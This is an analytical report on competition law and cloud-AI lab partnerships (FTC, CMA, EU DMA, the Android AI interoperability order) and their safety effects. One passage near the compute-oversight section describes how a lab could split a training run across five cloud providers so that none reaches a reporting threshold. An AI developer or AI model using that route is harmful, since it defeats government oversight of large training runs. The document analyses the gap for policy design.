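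American merger law can apply even when the investor doesn't gain control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "any part" of another company's shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, although it exempts shares bought purely as an investment. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the authorities in advance, is narrower and mainly covers assets and voting shares. Amazon invested in Anthropic through notes that convert into non-voting shares. A deal of that kind can involve billions of dollars without requiring a filing. The FTC can still challenge it if it learns of the deal and can prove the harm.

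### What the FTC found in the contracts

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions even when it suspects no offence. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It asked for their partnership agreements and the reasons for them, the practical effects on matters such as product releases and oversight, their own analyses of competition, documents about the supply of computing and other inputs, and whatever they had told other governments. The answers included information up to September 2024, and FTC staff published the results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

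The sums came from public reports:

| Partnership | Investment | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments total $24.3 billion, which the FTC announced as "more than $20 billion". FTC staff called the arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the investor as cloud revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company reasoned internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab it had invested in ran out of money.

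Each investor stands to gain if its lab becomes more valuable. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI's structure at the time reportedly capped Microsoft's profits at $92 billion. The deals also reportedly gave the investors a share of revenue, including revenue from customers who bought directly from the lab. Some of the companies had discussed the cloud partner eventually buying the lab outright, though others were less keen.

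The cloud companies' rights over the labs' decisions varied. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab, and at least one required the lab to give the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the lab was not allowed to launch a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or to keep a substantially better version for its own customers.

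Leaving a cloud provider would have been slow in any case. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Labs that use Amazon's or Google's own chips face a further obstacle, because those companies rent the chips only through their own clouds.

The most striking findings concern what cloud companies could learn from their AI partners. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, and sometimes the right to test or sell it. At least one provided for engineers to work inside the partner company, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and another saw its partner's weekly revenue. A third described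 its deal as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

These findings rest partly on the companies' internal documents, which makes them better evidence than press reports. But FTC staff anonymised much of the material, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained which term. The staff also didn't question competitors, and they stated that they did not assess the effect on competition.

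The five commissioners voted unanimously to release the report but disagreed about how much could be concluded from it. Lina Khan, then the chair, warned in the FTC press release that the partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the chapter on possible harms and said readers should skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about an industry. Ferguson, who became chair three days later, also wanted the agency to make sure that big technology companies don't control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat.

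Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared the objection and also worried that contracts between cloud companies and labs might contain conditions that restrict free speech. A clause requiring a lab to filter dangerous answers could attract this criticism, so an American enforcer won't necessarily see a partnership's safety condition as neutral.

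### How the British reviews ended

The CMA imposed no remedy in any of the four deals below. In 2024 it also found that Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral did not qualify for a merger review.

| Deal | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, September 2024 | Too small under both size tests |
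| Google and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later rise to control |

Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA treated this as a merger anyway, which closed a loophole. Its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

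Amazon's rights over Anthropic included consulting and advising its management on significant business issues. Amazon was also entitled to hear first about any potential change of control, with time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The CMA did not decide whether these rights amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. This outcome is a poor guide to how a new Amazon investment would be treated today, since Anthropic has grown enormously and the thresholds have changed. In a separate case, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA did rule on influence and decided that Google had not acquired it.

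The Microsoft case took 15 months and was the most informative. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since their 2019 deal. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating at the time, because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the industry was young. By the time the partnership mattered, the deadline for investigating the deal had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into control.

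The CMA suspected this because of events in November 2023. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which was responsible for holding the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of this less than an hour before the public announcement. It offered jobs to Altman and then to any employee who wanted to follow him, and a large majority of staff threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver", though Altman might not have returned without its support.

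The CMA also looked at computing and intellectual property. It found that Microsoft's position as supplier let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft influenced which commercial partners OpenAI worked with. But OpenAI had found other investors and made deals that didn't suit Microsoft. In January 2025, late in the investigation, the two companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It stressed that it was not declaring the partnership free of competition concerns.

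TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure to promote growth had shaped the decision. The CMA's published reasoning is coherent without that explanation, but the CMA admits there is no "bright line" between material influence and control, so it had considerable room for judgement.

### The dropped sale and the new terms of 2025

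American enforcers came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships. In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise capital. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Even the request for notice went well beyond ordinary merger law, as Barnett (2026) complains in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*.

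If Google had sold its stake in Anthropic, the race between AI labs might have become slightly fiercer. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to the *New York Times*, so it gains when Anthropic does well. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers enmity, which leads labs to take more precautions. However, Google's investment also gave Anthropic money, which can help it race harder. A competition authority would normally see the stake as a problem, because a company that profits from its rival's success has less reason to compete with it.

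The most important changes came from negotiation. From January 2025, OpenAI could buy new computing elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, although OpenAI still had to serve customers of its programming interface (API) from Microsoft's cloud. In October 2025, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, as Barnett notes. Under the same agreement, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company and kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial interest in two competing frontier labs.

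One review of OpenAI's restructuring, carried out under charity law, led to safety conditions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise non-profits, let the plan go ahead after OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt a model's release. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. A competition authority probably could not have imposed either condition.

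### Reading the terms for safety

None of the published terms gives an investor a vote on whether a model is safe enough. Several affect the decision indirectly.

One rule requires a lab to offer new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it sells them itself. A cautious lab might prefer to release a model to its own users first, watch for misuse for a month, and then open it to the partner's business customers. The rule forces the lab to release the model to both groups at once or to neither. Holding it back from both costs more revenue, so the rule probably favours an earlier wide release. The partner can also delay a release, because a lab without enough computing power can't serve a new model to the public.

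Early access can help or harm safety. A cloud company's security team may find flaws that the lab missed, but the company may also be developing a competing model, and learning the lab's methods helps it catch up. Suppose all the racers' capabilities are known, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and there is full enmity, meaning each racer considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's precaution is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If sharing its methods halves its lead, its precaution falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The example is crude, but it shows why a rule against passing information to the cloud company's own model developers could matter for safety as well as competition.

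A licence to a lab's technology can matter even more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A lab that stopped work on a dangerous model might then be unable to stop its investor from carrying on. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most economically valuable work. A technical judgement about how powerful a system had become could therefore end Microsoft's access, which gave both companies a financial reason to argue about it. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it has built such a system.

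A shared safety process protects people only if both partners have to get approval in practice, and there is an example of one failing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

There is less evidence on computing for safety work. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide resources between research, safety and commercial products, and nothing in the published decision contradicts this. But a supplier that controls the total amount of computing can still affect how much goes to safety. When computing runs short, customers complain at once, while few people object to postponing a safety experiment. Restrictions on use could have a similar effect. Microsoft agreed in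 January 2025 that OpenAI could build extra capacity elsewhere, but some of it had to be used primarily for training. Testing a finished model mostly means running it, so a narrowly drafted restriction of this kind could leave too little capacity for tests. A lab's managers can also neglect safety without pressure from an investor.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 showed the risk of relying on formal rights when reviewing a partnership. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no right to appoint anyone to it. It had influence because it could hire all of OpenAI's staff, and no condition about voting shares would have changed that.

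### What a condition could change

An authority with jurisdiction could clear a deal in exchange for commitments from the companies. Each commitment would have to remedy a competition problem, but some would also help safety.

| Term | Condition with a competition purpose | Effect on safety | What the investor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal release on the partner's cloud | Let the lab launch in its own service first | Allows a gradual release | Early sales |
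| Early access to models and methods | Keep them from the investor's own model developers | Protects the lab's lead | A cheap way to learn |
| Exclusive or dominant computing supply | Guarantee delivery and let the lab buy elsewhere | Makes it harder to squeeze safety work | Bargaining power |
| Licence to unreleased technology | No commercial use before the lab's own release | Lets the lab hold a model back | Insurance if the lab fails |

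The guarantee of supply is the easiest to defend, because it stops a cloud company from using computing to control a rival. The authority could add that the lab alone decides how to use the computing it buys. Requiring the lab to use a fixed share of it for safety would be harder to justify, because that has no obvious connection to competition. The licence condition is also difficult, since an investor that has put in billions can reasonably ask for some protection against losing everything. An authority might compromise by letting the investor use the technology only after a set period or if the lab became insolvent.

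General rules on switching between clouds would help with some of this without a merger review. An authority could also try to make outside safety testing one of its conditions.

Every right the investor gives up reduces what it will pay. The labs accepted these terms because they needed the computing power, and the FTC found that the three investors were by far the largest source of funding and computing power for their partners. Conditions that take too much from the investor could therefore leave a lab with less money for everything, including safety.

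### A deal worked through

Suppose a cloud company invests $6 billion in a lab at a $40 billion valuation, through notes that convert into a 15% non-voting stake. In return, the lab promises to spend $5 billion on the investor's cloud over five years. The lab uses $2 billion of computing a year and will buy 70% of it from the investor. The contract includes equal release, 30 days' early access to new models and a right to be consulted on major decisions.

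The lab's UK turnover is £60 million, so it fails the turnover test. The two companies supply 12% and 9% of AI model access in the UK, and their combined 21% is below the 25% needed for the share of supply test. In 2024 the review would have ended there, as Amazon's did. The newer route now applies because the cloud company has 40% of UK cloud supply and £5 billion in UK turnover, and the lab has British customers. The CMA could then reasonably find material influence, mainly because the lab would have trouble replacing the 70% of its computing that the cloud company provides.

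The European Commission would probably have to let the deal proceed, because the investor can't veto the budget or choose managers, and the lab's EU turnover is only €90 million, well short of the €250 million required by the main size test. In the United States, the non-voting notes would probably not require an advance filing. The FTC could still sue, but it would have to prove that the deal was likely to harm competition.

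The 70% figure matters most for safety. If the lab devotes 5% of its computing to safety, the share Gan assumes, that comes to $100 million a year. The investor supplies $1.4 billion of computing, so if it delivers a tenth less than it promised, the lab loses $140 million, more than its entire safety allocation. The lab would not have to take the whole cut from safety, but the investor could create pressure to cut safety work without mentioning it.

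Suppose the CMA would clear the deal only if the investor guaranteed supply, dropped equal release and kept early models away from its own developers. The investor might then value its 15% stake at $5.4 billion instead of $6 billion. If the lab accepted, it would raise $600 million less, enough to pay for about three and a half months of computing. If it still needed $6 billion, it would have to sell about 16.4% of itself at the new price.

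That looks like a fair trade for a lab with other offers. But if the conditions led the investor to withdraw and nobody replaced it, the lab would lose $6 billion and perhaps its place at the frontier. The effect on safety would depend on how careful the lab was compared with whoever took its place.

### Are the partnerships worth defending?

Barnett defends these partnerships as a sensible division of labour. Labs are good at invention, and cloud companies have capital and data centres. Venture capital firms may be unwilling to invest billions in a company without profits, and a young lab can't easily sell shares to the public. On this account, if authorities had blocked the deals, OpenAI might have remained obscure and the development of advanced models might have moved back inside the big technology companies. Critics should therefore compare the partnerships with what would have happened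 without them, rather than with an ideal market of well-funded independent labs, which was never available.

Barnett also doubts that Microsoft could keep OpenAI's technology to itself. OpenAI made a deal with Apple in 2024, and during 2025 it bought computing from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft, meanwhile, joined 26 large funding rounds in 18 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, including the labs Mistral and Inflection.

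The critics have the stronger argument about influence. The CMA, which had access to Microsoft's and OpenAI's internal documents, found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through computing, funding and consent rights. It found this even though Microsoft had no votes or board seats, which Barnett treats as strong evidence that Microsoft couldn't dominate OpenAI. OpenAI's deals with other companies also don't show that it could choose freely each time. The CMA found that one proposed collaboration in 2023, with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, didn't go ahead after OpenAI raised it with Microsoft.

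Events have mostly supported Barnett on exclusivity. By the end of 2025 both labs were buying from several cloud companies, although no authority had ordered them to. Scrutiny may have helped, since Microsoft gave up its observer seat and changed its terms during investigations. But OpenAI also needed more computing than one supplier could provide.

Neither side pays much attention to safety, and Barnett's comparison has mixed implications for it. Without the partnerships, fewer labs might have been racing, which would be safer under most of the race models. But there might also have been no frontier lab with a non-profit parent or a public-benefit charter, and power over the technology would have been more concentrated. The safety case for the partnerships therefore depends on whether those structures make labs more careful, and the events at OpenAI in November 2023 are not encouraging evidence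 that they do.

Buying from several clouds makes a lab less dependent on each one, but it doesn't reduce the total bill. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to spend $280 billion with Microsoft alone, of which OpenAI's share was $250 billion. If OpenAI paid that evenly over ten years, it would owe $25 billion a year, nearly twice its expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion.

Commitments of this size make it expensive for a lab to delay a model, whoever its suppliers are. A lab that spends three more months on testing loses sales but still owes for the computing. It would help if contracts let the lab postpone some purchases while it held back a model for safety reasons. Suppliers would resist, because they rely on these commitments when they build data centres. But when computing is scarce, they can sell the idle capacity to someone else, as one supplier noted in its own documents.

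## Opening the cloud market on which AI labs depend

Rules for the whole cloud market help every customer, including a lab whose investor escaped merger review, while a merger review can change the terms of only one partnership. In December 2026 the European Commission brought Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act, and the UK's CMA had concluded a year earlier that the two companies' customers rarely leave. But most of the barriers to switching that these authorities have studied constrain ordinary businesses much more than frontier labs.

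### What keeps a customer on a cloud

Cloud companies let customers bring data in for free and charge an "egress fee" to take it out. Amazon's list price starts at about 9 cents per gigabyte and falls to 5 cents for large volumes. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped the fee in early 2024 for customers who leave altogether, and the EU's Data Act (2023) bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027. Customers who use two clouds side by side can still face a fee. The amounts are tiny for a lab. The weights of a large model (the numbers that training produces) might fill 2 terabytes, which would cost less than $200 to send to another cloud, even if the training cost $1 billion.

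Discounts for committed spending matter far more. A customer promises to spend a set amount over several years in return for a lower price. For example, a retailer that has promised $10 million over three years and wants to leave after two must usually pay the shortfall. Frontier labs make much larger commitments of this kind, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is the extreme case.

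Software licences mostly affect older businesses. Microsoft's terms make two of its widely used products, Windows Server and the database SQL Server, more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on its own. A bank with thousands of programs built on these products has a strong reason to choose Microsoft's cloud. AI labs train their models on Linux, which is free, so the terms hardly affect them.

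Proprietary tools, such as a database that exists on only one cloud, force a departing customer to rewrite its programs. Labs rely more on open-source software, and Nvidia's CUDA works much the same on any cloud that rents out Nvidia chips. Nvidia's dominance therefore makes it easier to swap one cloud for another. However, a lab that trains on chips designed by Amazon or Google has to adapt its software before it can leave. Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's, which takes extra engineering but gives it more choice of supplier.

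To switch cloud suppliers, a lab also needs another supplier with enough capacity. Frontier models are harder to train on chips scattered across many data centres than on tens of thousands linked together in one place. Few suppliers have that many free at short notice, and rules on switching can't change that.

### The EU designates Amazon and Microsoft

In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), as it announced in *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). It opened a third into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

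Neither service meets the numerical thresholds. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) called this the unusual part of the case. The thresholds probably fit clouds badly because they count users, and someone who shops on a website that runs on AWS has no account with AWS. For a company below the thresholds, the Commission considers factors such as its size, its customers' switching costs and the other businesses it owns.

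On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered them gatekeepers for cloud computing. Its press release IP/26/1444, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), describes AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU and an "important gateway" between businesses and their customers. Both have led the market for many years, and their capacity and investment seem to have grown well beyond their competitors'. Their customers appear to face lock-in and high switching costs.

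The Commission separately found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appear to keep a large share of the increase. The Commission had no power to review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, but it now counts AI partnerships among its reasons to regulate the cloud services that support them. The press release gives no figures for these findings and qualifies most of them with "appear" or "seem".

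Amazon and Microsoft had disputed the premise when the investigations opened. Amazon argued that cloud customers have plenty of choice and low costs, and that designation could stifle invention and raise prices for European companies. Microsoft described the sector as innovative and highly competitive. *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, a statement from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accused both companies of locking in customers and extracting excessive profits. Amazon is right that the market is growing fast, but the growth comes largely from new work. A company can have a wide choice of clouds for a new project and still be unable to move its existing work to another provider.

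The Commission finalised its decision on 8 December 2026. AWS and Azure became the first cloud services covered by the DMA and have six months to comply, according to the Czech report *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* by Novinky.cz. Their deadline is therefore in early June 2027. Google's cloud is not covered, so a lab that depends on it does not benefit directly.

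Board Stewardship's *EU Moves To Classify Amazon & Microsoft Cloud Units As Digital Gatekeepers* overstates the resulting duties by listing them as interoperability, data portability and limits on self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). The DMA's main interoperability duties cover operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging, and its ban on self-preferencing is mainly about rankings. Legislators wrote the DMA with phones and search pages in mind, which explains the third investigation. If the Commission finds gaps, it can update the duties. It planned to report around May 2027, about 18 months after the November 2025 launch.

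Two existing duties could matter to a lab. The first bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using non-public data they generate on its service, so Microsoft couldn't study a lab's usage records on Azure to improve its own models. This duty is less likely to cover model designs and training methods that a lab shares under a partnership contract, because the lab doesn't generate them by using the cloud. The second forbids "disproportionate" general conditions for ending a service, and its value to a lab depends on how the Commission interprets it.

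### What the UK inquiry found

The communications regulator Ofcom referred the British cloud market to the CMA in October 2023, and an independent CMA panel published its final decision on 31 July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year.

A low switching rate alone proves little, since satisfied customers also stay. The panel's other evidence included that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns above their cost of capital, which rivals would normally compete away. It concluded that egress fees and technical barriers harm competition by discouraging customers from switching or using several clouds. It also found that Microsoft's licence terms disadvantage Amazon and Google in competing for customers who need Microsoft's software. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the conclusions.

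The panel decided that discounts for committed spending were not harming competition. That is defensible for ordinary customers, because a rival can bid for the whole contract at renewal and for any spending above the commitment in the meantime. But British regulators have thereby cleared the one contractual arrangement that firmly ties a frontier lab to its cloud supplier. The panel was assessing discounts across the market, and its reasoning doesn't easily apply to a contract in which the supplier also competes with its customer and is a major investor in it.

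The panel could have ordered remedies itself, but it recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have strategic market status in cloud services, because the newer regime lets the CMA adjust its requirements as the market changes. More than a year later, the CMA had not opened that investigation. However, its proposal to designate Microsoft for business software could give it a way to address some licence terms.

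### Moving a lab, in numbers

Suppose a lab rents 50,000 AI chips from one cloud at $2.50 per chip per hour, with 18 months left on the contract. The lab also stores 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of training data, saved models and logs there. A rival cloud offers the same computing power at the same price, but on a different kind of chip. If the lab switched, 60 engineers at $500,000 a year each would spend six months adapting its software.

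| Cost of leaving now | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 20 million GB × $0.05 | $1 million |
| Adapting the software | 60 × $250,000 | $15 million |
| Paying off the old contract | 50,000 × $2.50 × 13,140 hours | $1,643 million |

A ban on egress fees would save the lab $1 million out of $1,659 million, or 0.06%. The transfer would take only about 19 days over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. A rule that made the two clouds' software fully compatible might save most of the $15 million, but it couldn't make one company's chips work like another's.

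An ordinary customer gains more from the same ban. A retailer with 500 terabytes of data and a cloud bill of $1.2 million a year would pay about $29,000 to take its data out, which is 2.4% of its annual bill, compared with 0.09% for the lab.

To let the lab leave its supplier, a rule would have to cover the contract itself. An authority could, for example, limit the exit charge to the supplier's actual loss. If the supplier took a month to find another customer and then rented out the chips at $2.25, it would lose $91 million in the first month and $155 million over the remaining 17. The lab would pay $246 million instead of $1,643 million, saving $1.4 billion, about 1,400 times as much as the ban on egress fees would save it.

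Current law probably doesn't go this far. The Data Act lets customers leave with two months' notice, but it allows early termination penalties if the provider discloses them beforehand. The DMA's rule on disproportionate conditions covers "general" conditions, and Microsoft or Amazon could answer that it negotiated the lab's contract individually. Either company could also argue that holding the lab to its promise is proportionate because the company built data centres in reliance on it.

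This second argument has some force, because suppliers would charge more or build less if labs could leave cheaply. A 5% price increase would cost the lab in this example $55 million a year, whether or not it ever left, so a lab that expects to stay for many years might prefer to be locked in. An authority could limit the damage by applying the cap only if the supplier has failed to deliver the computing it promised or has used the relationship to help its own models.

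### Independence and cheaper computing

Being able to leave a cloud supplier makes a lab safer to the extent that it reduces the supplier's power over the lab's decisions. A supplier could restrict a lab's safety work by delivering too little computing, but it has to be more careful if the lab can leave for $246 million instead of $1.6 billion. Even $246 million is a lot of money for a lab, so the lower cost would strengthen its position in a serious dispute but do little in everyday ones.

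A lab's independence from its cloud supplier helps safety only if the lab is more careful than the supplier. A lab that wants to release a model quickly could use that independence to avoid a supplier's demands for more testing.

Academic researchers and independent evaluators are tied to their cloud providers in the same ways as other customers. Suppose an evaluator rents 64 chips for three months, at $2.50 per chip per hour, to test a model whose weights are public. The rental costs about $350,000, so a 10% price cut would save $35,000, enough for another ten days of tests. To test a lab's private model, though, the evaluator would first need the lab's permission. Some academic groups also rely on free credits that work on only one company's cloud. An evaluator using such credits might depend on the company that invested in the lab it is testing, and switching rules don't let it transfer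 the credits to another cloud.

Cheaper computing also reaches every developer, and in the model by Jensen and colleagues this can reduce safety. But prices may not fall much for now. As long as the world's supply of advanced chips limits how much AI companies can train, making it easier to switch clouds mostly changes who gets the chips. A large lab that can move quickly between clouds may even outbid a university for spare capacity.

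Smaller developers probably stand to gain the most from the remedies that authorities have considered. A start-up that sells a legal assistant based on someone else's model keeps its data in one cloud, uses that cloud's tools and has few engineers who could manage a move. Making it easier for such firms to switch adds little to the race at the frontier, because a new frontier lab needs billions of dollars of chips, and saving a million dollars on data transfer won't pay for them. A cap on charges for leaving a contract early, by contrast, would help both established labs and new frontier entrants, because an entrant could rent a large cluster without risking the company on a five-year contract.

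Using more clouds also creates security risks. Each supplier with a copy of a model's weights is another place from which someone could steal them, and a lab that moves to get cheaper chips may end up with a supplier with weaker defences. A lab can reduce these risks by encrypting the weights and choosing suppliers carefully, but it then has to check several companies' security instead of one.

### Who can see a large training run

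Some proposals for governing AI rely on cloud companies to notice who is training powerful models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that large computing providers could keep records of their biggest customers, verify what those customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce rules against them. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data or code.

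In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later.

Such schemes are easier to run when a few large companies do most of the business, because the government has fewer firms to supervise. Suppose providers have to report any customer that uses 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The lab with 50,000 chips could reach that threshold in about 58 days, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the lab gets 40% of that in practice. If it used a single provider, that provider would see the whole run and have to report it. But if the lab trained for 12 days with each of five providers, moving the unfinished model from one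 to the next, each would see only about a fifth of the total and none would have to report anything.

Egress fees don't prevent this today, because moving the unfinished model costs a few thousand dollars at most. The obstacles are long contracts, the difficulty of finding 50,000 linked chips five times over, and the differences between the clouds' systems. A strong switching remedy would try to lower these barriers. The remedies that authorities have adopted so far barely affect them, so they probably have little effect on oversight.

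Even in a concentrated cloud market, a government can learn about only some training runs from cloud suppliers, because Google and some other developers train models in their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also have a conflict of interest as inspectors, since they compete with labs whose training they would be monitoring. The DMA's ban on using business customers' data to compete with them reduces this problem, because a lab has less to fear from detailed records if its supplier can't share them with the supplier's own model developers.

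A better-designed reporting rule could work in a more open market. It would require every cloud provider above a certain size to report to one public body, which could add up each customer's computing across providers. The EU's AI Act already takes part of the burden off cloud providers by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. Providers' records would then help identify developers who fail to notify it.

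A competition authority couldn't normally create this reporting system, but it can avoid obstructing it. An order that makes clouds compatible can let providers check who their customers are and keep usage records, and can require that those records stay usable when a customer moves. Without a clause allowing these checks, a provider would have to worry that verifying a suspicious customer counted as an unlawful barrier to switching.

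## Writing an interoperability order with security conditions

An order that opens a phone to rival AI assistants has to deal with security far more directly than cloud rules do, because it gives the assistants' developers a way to access the owner's messages, accounts and microphone. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of its Android phone system to other companies' AI services. The order lets Google require a security test, partly designed for AI, before a rival can use the five most sensitive features.

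About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's explanation of the order, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Many of the features an assistant needs were available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's own assistant. The order is a specification decision, and the Commission issued another on Google's search data the same day, as it announced in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

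### Article 6(7) and the integrity exception

Both the order and its security conditions rest on Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access, free of charge, to the phone features that its own services use. That access must be as good as the access its own services get. If Gemini can read the screen, a rival assistant must be able to read it equally well, but Google doesn't have to build a feature that none of its own services has.

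The think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that the Commission was using a rule about operating systems to promote competition between AI services. The wording of the article is a good answer to this objection, because it covers features of the operating system but gives access to "providers of services" in general, and an AI assistant is a service.

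The DMA article's exception lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, which means roughly that the system still works as designed. An assistant that corrupts other programs threatens that integrity. An assistant that copies the user's messages into an advertising database might not, because the phone keeps working. Data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products, apply to the second case whether or not the exception does.

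### The 11 features

The Commission sorted the features into four groups. Three follow the steps of using an assistant: the user calls it, it works out what they want, and it acts. The fourth covers the computing power it needs throughout.

| Group | Features | What a rival assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle; always-on detection of a wake word | Respond to its own name while the user is cooking and the screen is off |
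| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence; ambient data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Show a flight number when the user's partner asks for it in a message |
| Actions | Structured integration with apps; screen automation; system integration | Read a shopping list and order the items in a supermarket's app |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; the developer's own on-device models; background execution | Summarise a document without an internet connection |

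Google must open these features on every Android phone, including those made by other companies, and can't pass the work on to the manufacturers. It has to supply documentation and let developers test their products in advance. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get that function at the same time as Google's own services.

Google also can't reserve a feature for the phone's default assistant, a practice that has until now been an effective barrier to rivals. Only the default assistant can use AppSearch, Android's searchable store of data from different apps, and a phone can have only one default. As Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a user who wanted to try a rival with full access would first have had to replace Gemini as the default.

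Restrictions like these can make rival products less private as well as less useful. Home Assistant, open-source home-control software, wanted its phone app to respond to a spoken wake word. Android does this for Google on a low-power audio chip, in an isolated process that can't send sound anywhere until it detects a likely match. Outside developers couldn't use the chip, so Home Assistant's developers ran the detection on the main processor instead. Battery use rose from about 1% to 15%, and the app needed full access to the microphone all day, according to *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), by Home Assistant's Android developer, Timothy Nibeaudeau. He advised the Commission and his project benefits from the order, but that doesn't change the technical point. The order lets his app use the same safer method as Google.

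### The five restricted features

For most of the 11 features, the user's consent is enough. For five of them, Google may also require a certificate.

Central access to app data lets an assistant search what many apps have stored on the phone, instead of querying each app separately. App developers and the user still choose what to share. But if the assistant is poorly secured, an attacker could get all of the shared data by breaking into the assistant alone, rather than into several apps.

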